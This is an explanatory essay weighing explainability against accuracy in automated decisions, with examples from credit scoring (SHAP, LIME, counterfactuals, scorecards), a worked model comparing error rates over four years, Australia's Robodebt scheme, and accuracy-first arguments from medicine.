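# Explanation and accuracy in automated decisions, and when a decision that cannot be explained should not be automated

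## What counts as an explained decision and what counts as a correct one

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces the score or recommendation that largely settles it. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to screen job applicants and sometimes to dismiss employees. Most use statistical models fitted to past cases, and some of those models predict well even though nobody, including the people who built them, can say why a particular applicant got a particular result. Some people argue that a wrong decision with an explanation is less of a problem than a right decision without one, because someone can find and correct the mistake, whereas an unexplained decision leaves people dependent on a system they cannot check. Others put accuracy first. Both sides use the words "explained" and "correct", each of which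 has several senses.

### From file to decision

The parts of an automated decision are easy to see in lending. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure from inside the American bank Wells Fargo. The lender fits a model to records of past customers, which show what it knew about each one at the time of application and whether that customer later defaulted. The model then estimates a new applicant's probability of default from their details. The lender approves the loan if the estimate is below a threshold it has already chosen, and declines it otherwise.

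As Nair and colleagues concede, the process is usually more complex in practice. A person guided by the score may make the final decision, either after reading the whole file or by simply approving whatever the score implies. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a refusal is harder to challenge when a person makes the final decision, because the applicant must work out both how the software produced the score and how that person used it.

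In a hypothetical case, a lender approves a loan when a model estimates the chance of repayment at above 0.80. Ruth's file still lists a debt she has repaid, and the model estimates her chance at 0.78. With a correct file, the estimate would have been 0.84. The lender refuses her without human review.

### Kinds of explanation

What Ruth can learn about this refusal depends first on the model. An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to result, and the usual example in credit is the points-based scorecard. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the conventional version, in which each category of a characteristic, such as heavy use of a credit limit or a recent missed payment, contributes a fixed amount. These amounts add up to a score in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of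 repayment. The threshold of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, or 1.39 in log-odds. Ruth's 0.78 is 1.27, and the 0.84 she should have had is 1.66. On a scorecard, she would see that the debt lowered her score by 0.39 and that she missed the threshold by only 0.12, so she could work out that she would have passed without the debt.

An opaque model gives Ruth no such lines, because it is too complex to trace or because the lender keeps it secret. She can instead get a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists questions that people commonly want such an explanation to answer, including what the main factors were and whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision.

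Feature attributions address the question about main factors by giving each input a share of the result. SHAP, one of the two common methods, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Nair and colleagues use a close relative of it that compares the refused applicant with an approved one. Suppose only two things differ between Ruth and the approved applicant A, debt and credit history, and write *f* for the score in log-odds. The share that belongs to the debt is then

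*E*(debt) = ½ { [*f*(debt of Ruth, history of Ruth) − *f*(debt of A, history of Ruth)] + [*f*(debt of Ruth, history of A) − *f*(debt of A, history of A)] }.

The formula averages two effects of swapping the debt, one with Ruth's history and the other with A's. In a purely additive model, the two effects are the same, so averaging makes no difference. It matters when the weight of a debt depends on the rest of the file.

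The answer also depends on who A is. If A is Ruth's double without the debt, the debt accounts for the whole gap of 0.39. If A is a more typical approved borrower who scores 0.90, the gap grows to 0.93, and in an additive model Ruth's short credit history might account for 0.54 of it. Her credit history is then the largest factor, and the false debt entry is second. Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar switch in a simulation, using the same model and applicant for both comparisons. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit. Delinquency was the largest factor when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use was the largest when she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers.

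LIME, the other common method, generates many slightly altered versions of Ruth's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Ruth would get a set of slopes showing, for example, roughly how much more recorded debt lowers the score for files like hers. The two methods can disagree. When Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, ran both on a model built from 32,581 loan applications, the methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked those eight in only loosely related orders (a rank correlation of 0.43, which could easily be chance with eight items). LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

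Lenders rarely send applicants any of these numbers. They send reason codes, short standard phrases for the few factors that counted most, partly because American law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Ruth's letter might list "level of existing debt", which would prompt her to check her records. A lender that used the typical borrower as its comparison and gave a single reason would write "length of credit history", which would be true but would not help her find the mistake.

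A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, usually the smallest such difference that a search can find. Several can be true of the same decision. Ruth would have got the loan if her recorded debt had been lower, and perhaps also if she had earned somewhat more or asked for less. Only the explanation about debt would alert her to an error in that figure. Huang and Grote give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank holds outdated figures for her debts. She will spot the error if the counterfactual happens to concern her debt-to-income ratio, but nothing ensures that it will. Huang and Grote think it would be simpler to show her the file and ask whether it is right.

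Finally, a language model can write the explanation in ordinary prose. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model (2.7 billion parameters) an applicant's profile and the four strongest factors behind the applicant's high-risk score, each marked as raising or lowering the risk. In the case they audited, the text presented the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk, although the attributions had all three lowering it, and it left out the loan amount, by far the largest factor. One case from a weak model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Evidence from a somewhat different task, in which language models explain their own outputs, points the other way. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they had its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

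### Explanation and justification

A true answer to "why?" is not always an explanation. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*, observe that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may well be a reason why a bank refused somebody, just as "because I said so" is a reason why a child gets no more sweets. They count a reason as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. In Ruth's case, "length of credit history" meets the third condition but arguably not the first two.

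*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) takes a distinction between explanation and justification from the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri. An explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification gives the grounds on which the decision is right and just. Those grounds normally include a rule that covers more than the individual case. The explanation of Ruth's refusal is complete and accurate: her file listed an unpaid debt, which lowered her score from 0.84 to 0.78, below the threshold. The justification would be that the lender's policy is to refuse people whose circumstances put their chance of repayment at 0.80 or less, and that Ruth is such a person. She isn't, so the refusal is not justified.

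A decision can also be justified without being explained. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) states that a justification need not describe the actual decision-making process. A loan officer could defend the refusal of an applicant with three loans currently in default by pointing to the lender's policy, without knowing how an opaque model had reached its score. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people mostly need this kind of understanding, of why a decision is correct, and that opening an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny serves them less well. Huang and Grote use "justification" more widely, to cover whether an institution may use a model at all, across everyone it affects. The narrower sense, the reasons that make one decision right under the rules that govern it, applies to Ruth's refusal.

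### Contesting and recourse

Ruth can contest the refusal or seek recourse. Contesting means challenging the past decision as mistaken in order to have it reversed, which Ruth would do by sending the lender proof that she repaid the debt. Recourse means taking the decision as valid and changing her circumstances to get a better one next time, for example by paying down a credit card, waiting some months and applying again. Recourse might well get her the loan, but she would have had to wait and change her finances because of the lender's error, and the false entry would still be on file.

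Information that helps with recourse often does little to help someone contest a decision, and vice versa. Recourse requires facts a person can change, such as savings, while contesting may depend on facts nobody can change. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that he would have been hired had he been white. He can't use that information to improve his application, but it gives him strong grounds for a complaint. They also distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that contesting requires understanding the rationale as well as the system. Ruth has to know that unpaid debts are supposed to count against applicants before she can argue that hers should not have.

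Even where recourse is the right aim, a true explanation can fail to provide it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of written rules, including those for American public housing. One family in the test had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that brought its assets under the limit would be refused again because of the home. In 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several possible reasons, the strongest commercial models gave enough of the reasons that an applicant who addressed them would succeed. Small open models did so in 23 to 70 percent. When there were four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84 percent.

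### Three levels of correctness

Whether the decision to refuse Ruth was wrong depends on the standard. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish three decisions about the same person, each coded as 1 for approval or 0 for refusal.

- **The decision that matches the true outcome:** *d\** = *y*, where *y* is 1 if the applicant would in fact repay. They call this decision normatively correct, meaning only that it achieves what the lender itself is trying to do.
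- **The decision the true features warrant:** *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here *x* stands for the applicant's real circumstances, *p*(*x*) for the actual probability that someone in those circumstances repays, and τ for the threshold. They call this decision epistemically correct.
- **The decision actually made:** *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here *x̃* is the file as the lender holds it and *p̂* is the model's estimate.

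The actual decision can differ from the warranted one because the model misjudges the probability, marked by the hat, or because the file misstates the facts, marked by the tilde. In Ruth's case, the file was wrong. The lender's decision was 0 and the warranted decision was 1, provided the model's 0.84 for her correct file is about right. This is an assumption, since nobody can observe *p* directly, but it would be awkward for a lender that relies on the same model every day to dispute it. Equally accurate models can also give the same person different decisions, which is known as predictive multiplicity, and it is then unclear what that person's features warrant.

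A second applicant, Paul, has a correct file. The model gives him a 0.84 probability of repaying, and the lender approves the loan. A year later he loses his job and defaults. The actual and warranted decisions were both 1, and the decision that matches the outcome was 0, even though nobody made a mistake. If 0.84 is accurate, about 16 in every 100 borrowers like Paul will fail to repay, and a lender that sets its threshold at 0.80 has accepted that in advance. One can object to the threshold, but that is an objection to the lender's policy. Which decision is warranted also depends on what the lender recorded. If Paul's file had shown that his employer was closing, the same threshold might have warranted a refusal.

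We don't know whether Ruth would have repaid. Lenders usually observe repayment only for loans they have made, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, and this gap in the evidence is called selective labels. She might have been one of the 16, in which case her refusal was still unwarranted and matched the outcome only by luck.

### Four combinations

A decision can be explained or unexplained, and right or wrong. In the table, "right" means warranted by the applicant's true features, and "explained" means that the applicant gets a true account of the factors that determined the result.

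| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained** | Paul gets his loan, with a scorecard on which he can see the points that took him to 0.84. | The lender refuses Ruth, and its letter lists the debt she has repaid. |
| **Unexplained** | Paul gets his loan from an opaque model, and neither he nor the loan officer can say what earned him 0.84. | The lender refuses Ruth, and its letter contains only the result. |

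Sorted by outcome instead, both of Paul's cases would move to the "wrong" column after his default, and nobody could place Ruth's in either.

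## The argument that explained errors are safer than unexplained successes

The argument for preferring explained errors to unexplained successes concerns their effects over years. If a lender explains why it wrongly refused Ruth, the explanation can lead to a correction, but a lender that correctly approves Paul with an opaque model learns nothing from the result. The argument appears to have no single founding text, but different writers have defended its premises, which fall into two parts.

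The premises about correction are:

1. People who know the reasons for a decision can spot mistakes that they would otherwise miss.
2. Once someone has spotted a mistake, the organisation can reverse that decision.
3. The reasons also point to the faulty rule or record behind the mistake, so the organisation can repair it and avoid making the same mistake about other people.
4. An explained system's errors therefore become fewer over time.

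The premises about dependence are:

5. A right answer without reasons teaches nobody how to make the decision, check it or take over from the system.
6. As an organisation comes to rely on such answers, it stops using the people who could judge cases for themselves.
7. Circumstances change, and a model fitted to past cases becomes less accurate.
8. People who never knew why the system worked do not notice when it starts to fail, so its errors increase.

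If this is right, an explained system can eventually leave fewer errors uncorrected than an unexplained one that was more accurate at first.

### How reasons lead to corrections

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, defends the premises about correction. He argues that people who think only results matter are wrong to measure the model's accuracy, because it is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions an organisation makes with the model. Staff may follow the model too readily or ignore it, as several experiments have found, and the organisation may or may not correct its mistakes afterwards.

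According to Buijsman, whether someone needs an explanation to contest a decision depends on what went wrong. If the data were false or incomplete, as in Ruth's case, it helps most to know what data the organisation used. If the reasoning was faulty, he sees no good substitute for an explanation. Suppose an applicant accepts every fact on her file, but the model lowered her score for changing jobs, even though she moved to a better-paid one. She can't object to this unless she knows that the job change counted against her.

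He considers one candidate, a procedure where the applicant proposes a different dividing line between approval and refusal, and the organisation tests it against its current one. He replies that with an opaque model, nobody knows where the current line is. An applicant can always point to some other model that would have approved her, but this gives the lender no reason to switch unless someone can say what the current model got wrong.

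Buijsman's claim that explanations help developers repair errors is weaker. Sometimes developers can diagnose a fault from the pattern of errors alone. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess that the moon's colour and shape caused the mistake. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, and he thinks explanations would probably allow more targeted fixes. But he concedes that this may be wishful thinking, because developers can do little with a neural network except retrain it on more or different data. Newer methods can isolate and change parts of a network, though not always with the intended effect. By contrast, a lender with a scorecard can change the points for a job move. His claim is therefore much more plausible for interpretable models than for opaque ones with post-hoc explanations.

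He also argues that because giving and following reasons takes effort, people would probably not have kept doing it for important decisions unless it improved those decisions. This is fairly weak evidence, since people also give reasons to persuade others or to avoid blame, which could be enough to keep the practice going.

Buijsman limits the argument by granting that people who care only about results have no objection to an opaque system if it still gives better results once the difficulties of oversight and correction are counted. So he does not claim that an explained system must give better results in the long run. That depends on how fast its errors fall and what happens to the opaque system. He goes on to propose roles for opaque models that leave people able to explain the final decision.

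### Intellectual debt

The best-known source for the premises about dependence is *Intellectual Debt* (2019), by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. He uses the term for what people take on when they accept answers that work without finding out why they work. His main example is drug discovery. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Doctors used it in the meantime, and the explanation suggested ways to look for better painkillers. Zittrain thinks machine learning is spreading this reliance on unexplained answers to many more fields, and that society is taking on a lot of intellectual debt without keeping track of it.

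Zittrain worries that a good record on ordinary cases reveals little about unusual ones. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways a person wouldn't notice, and Google's image classifier then labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain argues that a system with some theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool. He expects organisations to build such models into larger systems and forget about them while the training data goes out of date. He also expects the answers to become harder to check as organisations stop using the people who used to produce them. He argues that people without a theory lack the warning that comes when a theory's predictions start to fail.

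Zittrain is also concerned about how automated systems will interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary book about flies was on sale through Amazon for $1.7 million. He watched the prices for a few days and found that one seller always charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059 percent of the first seller's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27 percent. Eisen could diagnose this from outside because both rules were simple multiplications. Zittrain expects thousands of interacting machine-learning models to be far less predictable.

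Zittrain accepts some intellectual debt. He says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and that an unexplained pizza recipe is harmless. He wants people to keep track of where they rely on unexplained answers and to preserve the data and algorithms so that researchers can look for the missing theory, especially where the stakes are high.

The comparison with drugs also suggests an objection, because doctors can use trials and records of side effects to find out whether a drug works without knowing its mechanism. A lender can likewise compare predicted defaults with actual ones and see that an opaque model is failing, even if it can't say why. The premise that nobody notices such failures is therefore true only where outcomes are slow or missing, or where nobody counts them. This is partly the case in lending, since a default can take years and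 the lender doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the model drifts towards refusing good borrowers, the default figures may even improve.

Another difficulty is that Zittrain's "theory" is more than an explanation of a decision. A scorecard shows exactly how many points Ruth lost for her debt, but not why debts of that kind predict default, or whether they still will next year. A lender can use a fully traceable scorecard for a decade without understanding its customers any better. Interpretable models can therefore carry intellectual debt too, and they also become outdated.

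### A four-year example

An invented example shows how the two parts of the argument combine. Two lenders each make 10,000 decisions a year. The lender with the explained system starts with 10 percent of its decisions wrong, reverses a tenth of its errors on appeal, and cuts its error rate by a fifth each year through repairs. The lender with the unexplained system starts with only 6 percent wrong and reverses a twentieth of its errors, since applicants have less to go on. Its model drifts, which adds one percentage point to the error rate each year. In year *t*, the errors left standing are

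explained: 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹ × 0.90

unexplained: 10,000 × [0.06 + 0.01(*t* − 1)] × 0.95

| Year | Explained | Unexplained | Explained, running total | Unexplained, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 570 | 900 | 570 |
| 2 | 720 | 665 | 1,620 | 1,235 |
| 3 | 576 | 760 | 2,196 | 1,995 |
| 4 | 461 | 855 | 2,657 | 2,850 |

The explained system leaves fewer errors each year from the third year on, and by the end of the fourth it has left fewer in total. Changing the assumptions one or two at a time shows which ones matter.

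| Assumptions | Explained system better each year from | Ahead in total from |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| No successful appeals against either system | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| Both systems drift by one point a year | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| Repair but no drift | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Drift but no repair | Year 5 | Year 8 |
| Neither repair nor drift | Never | Never |
| Both systems repaired at the same rate, no drift | Never | Never |

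Appeals hardly affect the result. Over four years, they reverse about 295 of the explained system's errors, while repairs prevent about 1,050. Without repair or drift, the explained system would leave 330 more errors than the unexplained one every year, and appeals would have to reverse more than 43 percent of its errors to close that gap. The result depends on the first lender changing its rules in response to individual mistakes, and on the second lender doing nothing similar. If the second lender checks its results and retrains its model each year, most of the explained system's advantage disappears.

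It is also optimistic to assume a steady cut of a fifth each year, because organisations tend to fix the easy faults first. The assumption makes sense only if "wrong" means unwarranted, since no repair can prevent defaults like Paul's.

The totals also don't show who bears the errors. In the first two years, the explained system leaves 385 more people with a wrong decision than the unexplained one would have, and most of them gain nothing from the improvement in year four. The totals also count all errors alike, but people wrongly given a loan seldom appeal, so any help applicants give in correcting the system will mainly concern wrongful refusals.

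### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used a rule that anyone could state in a sentence to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The rule was wrong, and the government kept using it for about four years. According to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the Department of Human Services, which administered welfare payments, compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with what each recipient had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often a full year. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefits, the department demanded repayment. The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

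Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. The software averages her A$13,000 income over the whole year, which gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$2,275 in total. But she declared her income correctly and owes nothing. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the commission.

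Officials had evidence of the error before the scheme began. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 percent of them differed, according to a summary of the commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. This check would have worked equally well on a model that nobody could explain. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, a view they could reach only because they knew the rule. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet and told ministers that how overpayments were calculated would not change.

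The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online process, had debts based on averaging. Journalists were reporting debts that were plainly wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it.

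Recipients were in a worse position than the officials and critics. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the commission found it virtually impossible to work out from the department's documents. This supports the premise that people need reasons to spot mistakes, and it means Robodebt was only partly an explained system. Still, some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight.

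The department followed the tribunal's ruling in each case but kept averaging for everyone else. An appeal to the tribunal's higher level would have made the rulings public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that officials, by not appealing, avoided the bad publicity an appeal would certainly have brought. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

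Other checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. He had received an untrue account of how officials had resolved the earlier legal concerns, and ministers cited his report for years afterwards. In August 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that averaging was not allowed, and the government left the advice in draft. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on the method.

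Reversing a single error can therefore be a way to avoid fixing the rule that caused it. The lender in the four-year example uses successful appeals to improve its rules, whereas each reversal at the Department of Human Services settled one person's complaint and left the rule in place. The government backed down only after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, confirmed in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. A second Federal Court case ended with a declaration to the same effect, and in November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop relying solely on averaging.

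The scheme was supposed to provide most of A$1.7 billion in savings over five years. The commission reports that the government instead refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The article also reports that some recipients went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme.

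A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the rule's simplicity eventually helped. Because everyone knew what the department was doing, a single declaration about averaging undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. With an opaque model, lawyers might have had to challenge the debts one by one or rely on statistics. But the rule had been just as simple since 2014, and that had helped little until a case reached a court the department could not ignore.

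Robodebt also complicates the premises about dependence. Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted recipients and employers before deciding whether there was a debt. The department cut most of this work to save money, and later had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. An organisation can evidently stop using human judges even when the software follows a rule that any of them could apply by hand.

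The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules behind them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems, a procedure for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings, and the publication of first-level rulings. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, credits the commission's report with prompting significant provisions in the bill for a replacement tribunal. The new tribunal began work in October 2024.

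These proposals go well beyond better explanations because an explained error gets corrected only if someone has both the power and the motive to correct it. The tribunal's members understood the error and were willing to act, but they could cancel only the debts that came before them. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, but they were counting on the savings. Private lenders have good reason to repair rules that approve bad loans, because they lose money on those loans, but a wrongful refusal like Ruth's costs the lender only some interest it never knew it could have earned.

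## The case for accuracy first

Robodebt's rule was easy to state, but some of the clearest early evidence against it came from comparing its results with manual calculations. People who put accuracy first think such comparisons should decide whether an organisation may use a system. If a system gets more cases right than the alternatives, they see little reason to give up the extra correct decisions for an explanation.

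### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Like Zittrain, he mentions aspirin. He also cites lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they could see that patients got better.

Plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer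 and dying than in the control group.

London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation where people know little about causes. He would limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on, compare it with current practice in trials before doctors rely on it, and keep checking it as circumstances change. Buijsman reads him as holding that accuracy is the only relevant consideration in using such a system, but that reading leaves out these conditions.

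London's main concern is what happens to patients when a hospital chooses a less accurate system. Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease. An opaque model detects 95 percent of the cases and an interpretable one detects 90 percent, so choosing the interpretable model means missing 50 more sick people. If it also wrongly flags 7 percent of the healthy people instead of 5 percent, another 1,980 will have follow-up tests they don't need. He thinks anyone who prefers the simpler model must show that it benefits patients enough to justify these losses. In lending, the less accurate model harms people who are refused loans they would have repaid, and borrowers who take on debts they can't afford. The argument applies only where the opaque model is more accurate, which is often disputed.

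### What makes a system reliable

London's argument needs an account of when people may trust a system they can't follow. Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2019) applied this idea to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. They compared a simulation to an espresso machine, where a good cup gives you reason to expect another only if the machine is reliable.

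In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) extend the theory to medical software. They argue that doctors can trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program if the program is reliable, and that four kinds of evidence indicate reliability. Developers check the program's answers against known solutions and real observations. They test whether a result reflects the disease or a quirk of the model. They use methods with a record of success in earlier systems. Finally, experts in the field judge whether the system and its results make sense.

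A high test score alone does not meet this standard. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of a neural network built to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it got only 48 percent right, which suggests that it had learned a real pattern in the photographs the first time. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had no scientific grounds for inferring it from the distance between a person's eyes.

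This makes computational reliabilism more demanding than the view that accuracy is enough, and arguably more dependent on explanation. Experts can reject the face classifier because they know it uses only faces. If a lender's model has hundreds of inputs, they can't judge whether it uses them sensibly without learning something about how it works. Durán and Jongsma add transparency to their list of indicators and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory does not require it.

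The case for accuracy first is more convincing when it addresses post-hoc explanations. A method that draws a heat map or a decision tree to explain a model's output is itself software that a doctor can't fully examine, so she has to trust two systems instead of one. This objection applies to SHAP and LIME, which can disagree about the same model, but not to a scorecard, because the model is its own explanation.

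A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. This disagreement shows that a hospital can't simply rely on test results from another country, though it doesn't prove that the software was wrong.

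Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction is compatible with both choices, so Durán and Jongsma want a doctor to decide. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical software that lacks explanations.

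Ruth's lender used the score to decide her application without human review, so this defence of opaque models does not clearly cover what the lender did. The lender could answer that it had already weighed the risks when it set the threshold at 0.80.

### Other ways to get what explanations promise

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want an interpretable model to achieve some other goal, and that they should look for the best way to achieve that goal. A loan officer, for example, might want an explanation to justify relying on a score. Krishnan answers, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that a sufficiently reliable procedure already provides that justification, whereas tracing how a neural network reached its output may not. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of Krishnan's paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, repeats her comparison of such tracing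 to a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

People also want explanations so that they can detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that an organisation can find bias by comparing a system's results across groups, and can reduce it with techniques that also work on opaque models. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law review article, argues that discrimination law can hold organisations accountable without transparency.

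Krishnan's third case is reconciling human and machine judgement when they conflict. Track records can help. If a lender's officers have usually been right when they overruled the model about self-employed applicants, the next officer has a reason to do the same. But she may not know what kind of case she is facing. If she thinks the model's output doesn't reflect an applicant's new contract, she needs to know at least whether the contract was among its inputs. Krishnan doesn't claim to have a decisive argument for abandoning interpretability.

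Another argument compares software with the people it replaces. In 2018 a British House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that such demands can hold software to a higher standard than people meet. A credit officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant and later give respectable reasons for approving the loan, unaware that the clothes influenced her. A judge may settle on a fair result and then search for a precedent to support it. Zerilli and colleagues still want software to explain its decisions, but with the kind of reasons people ordinarily give for their actions rather than an account of its internal workings.

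The reasons people give for a decision may be poor evidence of what caused it, but they commit the person who gives them. If an officer says she refused Ruth because of an unpaid debt and Ruth produces the receipt, the officer has to reconsider or find another reason. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. One reason to want a higher standard is scale, since a bank's model can repeat one mistake in every branch, while a prejudiced officer affects only her own applicants.

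The legal argument in *The Case Against Explainability* starts with why courts and public agencies give reasons. Giving reasons improves the decision, helps people challenge it, respects everyone involved as capable of acting for reasons, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. A judge who knows she must write an opinion works more slowly, and may change her mind when she finds she can't defend her first view. Attaching an explanation to a model's score doesn't improve the score in this way. The paper concludes that explanations of AI decisions are good only at strengthening authority, which is dangerous because a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a wrong decision. Babic and Cohen (2024) add that current explanation methods often can't guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame.

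This argument leaves out the people who choose the model. A lender that has to write "recently changed jobs" in its refusal letters may reconsider using that factor. If a letter gives Ruth's debt as the reason, she can also use it to challenge the refusal, whether a person or a program wrote it. Still, the law accepts some decisions without reasons. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, and courts rely on their deliberations to restrain them.

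### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these arguments assume that someone can find out how often a system is right. A drug trial follows both the patients who received the drug and those who did not, but a lender has outcomes only for the people it lent to, a problem known as selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The lender approves 600, of whom 30 default, and refuses the other 400. If a decision is right when it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default, 570 of the approvals were right. The number of right refusals is the number of the 400 who would have defaulted.

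| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Right approvals | Right refusals | Share of all decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 570 | 400 | 97% |
| 100 | 570 | 300 | 87% |
| 300 | 570 | 100 | 67% |
| 400 | 570 | 0 | 57% |

The lender's records are the same in every row. It can truthfully report that 95 percent of its borrowers repay, but it knows only that its accuracy is between 57 and 97 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but 87 and 67 percent are both plausible, and most people would judge systems with those accuracies very differently.

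The gap also makes it hard to compare models, and the case for accuracy depends on such comparisons. A lender can test a new model on its 600 existing borrowers, but the old model selected those people. The test won't show whether the new model is better at finding good borrowers among the 400 applicants the old one rejected, or whether it would approve many bad ones.

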